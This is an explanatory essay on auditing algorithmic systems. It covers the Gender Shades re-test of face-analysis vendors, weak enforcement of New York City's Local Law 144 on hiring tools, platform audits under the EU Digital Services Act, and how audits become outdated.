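| Re-test | The auditor relies on the company's word | ORCAA reported HireVue's own account of its progress on the remedies |
| Penalty | The regulator rarely looks for breaches | New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, described below |

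### A public audit that changed products

The clearest evidence that publishing an audit can change products comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). It followed up on Gender Shades, an earlier audit which found that software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. The companies had received their results before publication, and within seven months all three had released new versions. In August 2018 the researchers ran the same portraits through the new versions and products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

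| Error rate | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, made about as many mistakes on this group as the named companies had made a year earlier.

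This comparison is not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies may have planned their updates before they saw the results, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as different research budgets. Both tests used the same portraits, so a company could also have tuned its software to them. But the timing of the updates and the size of the improvement for darker-skinned women make it likely that the publicity at least sped up the work.

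IBM's case shows why an outsider should do the re-test. In February 2018 IBM announced that its new model misclassified about 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women in photographs IBM had assembled itself. In their re-test, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17 per cent for the same group. Different photographs and settings may explain part of the gap, but a reader who had only IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

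Publicity does not force a company to act. Amazon disputed the relevance of the re-test, arguing that guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them. A company may also decide that a product is a bad idea even after making it more accurate. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex.

### Null compliance in New York

Gender Shades had advantages that few audits share. Outsiders published it, named the companies and gave every product the same test. Under New York City's Local Law 144, each employer posts its audit on its own website, and the city keeps no central collection.

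In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job-seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites, looking for the audit report and the notice telling applicants that the employer uses an automated tool. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

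The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see how it decided.

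Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An observer who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law. The employer may also be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if the law covered all 267, to 100 per cent, if it covered only those 14.

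Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers' survey, and 23 of them said New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools. Avoiding them could protect applicants from a biased tool, or it could return applicants to recruiters who are equally biased and whom nobody audits.

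Some employers had probably seen their audit results and chosen not to publish them. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Another employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This may help explain why Wright and colleagues found so few published ratios below 0.8. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise that a small fine is safer than giving evidence to people who could sue.

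The study was an early snapshot, and its sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send afterwards. Even a longer search would not solve the basic problem, but the city could solve much of it by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a short reason. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements.

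### The state's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was poorly prepared to enforce Local Law 144. Its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the agency's approach as "education-first".

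In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had identified one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

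The 17 possible breaches are unproven, and one company may account for several. They come from companies that had already published audits, because the agency took its list of companies from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that the agency missed faults in documents it already had. It gives no estimate of how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

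The agency relied mainly on complaints, but these rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints, and operators sent 75 per cent of them to the wrong place. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Even with a working telephone line, few applicants would know they had anything to report, because they cannot see the breach when an employer hides its tool.

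The penalties are also modest, at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If the city counted one violation a day at the top rate, an employer that broke the rules for 90 days would owe $135,000. If the city notices one breach in 17, the expected penalty is about $8,000, which could well be less than the cost of an audit and is far less than the cost of a discrimination suit.

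The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record and route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and track whether employers renew their audits each year. But it said that it had seen no evidence of widespread breaches and that its resources were limited, and it declined to investigate the potential breaches fully, research why complaints were so rare, or set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to look for breaches without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency has this power and seldom uses it.

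A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over around the start of 2026 with more money and a stronger interest in enforcement. In May he reported an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the agency's history, although only 409 of the posts were filled (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He named about a dozen companies the agency had pursued over issues such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, but did not mention Local Law 144. In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in preparation for tougher enforcement.

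A city council bill introduced in May would create an office for AI oversight within the agency to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither measure would by itself correct an employer's tool.

Government auditors often return to check whether their recommendations were followed. In August 2026 the Comptroller published a follow-up to an older audit of how the city governs its own use of AI. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the city had only partly carried out recommendations made in 2023. A similar follow-up on Local Law 144 would show whether the agency kept its promises.

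### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to ignore an audit. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content and reducing risks to users. In the first round, Google and Meta hired the accounting firm EY, TikTok hired KPMG, and X hired FTI Consulting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing AI.

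These auditors had to reach firm conclusions without agreed benchmarks. The Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content "in a timely manner", but gives no number of hours. The European Commission's rules for the audits require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform's target were to answer 95 per cent of reports within 48 hours, the auditor could easily check whether it had done so. It would be harder to judge whether 48 hours is fast enough, and two auditors could accept quite different targets from two platforms. Readers therefore can't rank the platforms by their number of "positive" conclusions.

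Under the Act, an auditor who reaches anything less than a "positive" overall opinion must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information.

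The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and the second round a year later. They publicly record what auditors criticised and how platforms responded, so the next year's auditor can check whether a platform did what it promised. It is less clear that the audits have led to penalties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for the poor quality of its public advertisement database and for obstructing researchers' access to data. But it had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which gives platforms good reason to take a bad audit seriously. However, a list of completed measures doesn't show that users came to less harm, which would have to be measured separately.

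### How an audit goes out of date

An audit describes one version of a system, used on certain people with certain settings. If the vendor replaces the model, the employer starts recruiting in another city, or a manager raises the cut-off score, the old result may no longer hold. A new cut-off is the easiest change to overlook because it doesn't require changing the software. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women taking a test, interviewing only the top scorers turned a small gap into a large one.

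Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. The EU AI Act instead requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, unless the maker had planned for the change in its original assessment. The Digital Services Act requires platforms both to have a yearly audit and to assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before they introduce it.

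| Approach | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly audit | It has a predictable cost, and outsiders can see when it is overdue | A fault that appears soon after the audit |
| Audit after a change | It examines a new model, cut-off or use when the risk is highest | Changes in the applicants, and changes that the company calls minor |
| Continuous monitoring | It detects a shift in results within weeks | Any harm that the chosen measure doesn't cover |

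Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants a month, and its vendor introduces a fault one month after the yearly audit. About 11,000 people will go through the faulty tool before the next audit. A monthly check could catch the fault after 1,000, but small monthly samples produce false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, for each group the employer monitors. The employer can reduce this chance by investigating only when several monthly checks show the same problem, but it will then react more slowly to real faults.

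Auditing on fixed dates works especially poorly for hiring tools built on general-purpose models, because the developer may update the underlying model several times a year. Audits triggered by changes suit these tools better, but only if the developer tells its customers about updates and someone other than the vendor can decide what counts as a major change. The most sensible arrangement for a hiring tool is probably to have the employer's staff monitor selection rates, require a new audit when the model, the cut-off or the use changes, and have the yearly auditor check the monitoring records and the change log.

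### Whether results help without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it relies on readers to act on what employers publish. Its designers hoped applicants would avoid biased employers and employers would then choose fairer tools. A person can complain to the city if an employer has no audit, posts no summary or gives no notice, but not because the impact ratio is low.

Applicants get little from these audits. The students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search and often found no report. None of the reports they did find explained the figures well enough to guide a decision. Gerchick and colleagues also had great difficulty finding and archiving the audits. An applicant who understood a ratio of 0.7 could ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one. Her only other choice would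 be not to apply, and she would have no figures on whether human recruiters elsewhere treat people like her any better.

Buyers are better placed, because an employer can demand a vendor's results before signing a contract and has staff who can read them. But each ratio reflects a different pool of applicants and a different cut-off. A vendor with a ratio of 0.9 among graduate accountants may do worse than a rival with 0.8 when both are tested on the same warehouse applicants. Gender Shades put pressure on companies partly because anyone could easily compare the products. Published hiring audits would be more useful to buyers if vendors also reported results on a shared test.

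A low ratio could matter most in court, where it might support a claim that a tool discriminates in effect. That legal risk is also an employer's best reason to hide a low ratio, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish honestly. The federal equal-employment agency would normally learn of such a ratio only if somebody complained. The federal retreat from claims based on unequal results weakens the legal route. Charlotte Burrows, who used to chair the agency, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil-rights law is still one of the few existing means of holding employers to account for automated decisions.

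State law may matter more in the next few years. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires notices instead of audits but lets courts consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a claim. That gives employers a reason to test, but less reason to publish the results than to have good ones ready for trial.

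Levine doubts that disclosure can correct large imbalances of power. In *Remarks as Prepared* (Levine, 2026), a speech mainly about companies that use personal data to set prices, he rejected "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" as the solution and argued for clear rules such as a minimum wage. His argument fits hiring tools fairly well, because applicants can't negotiate with a screening model, just as delivery workers can't negotiate with a pay algorithm.

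A strict pass mark of 0.8 would fail some fair tools by chance when groups are small, and give employers even more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A city could instead require an employer whose ratio fell below 0.8, on a large enough sample, to explain the gap, show that the tool picks good workers, and either correct the gap or justify keeping it. A second audit would follow six months later. The Digital Services Act already treats platforms roughly this way, and such a rule would give New York's inspectors a clear requirement to enforce.
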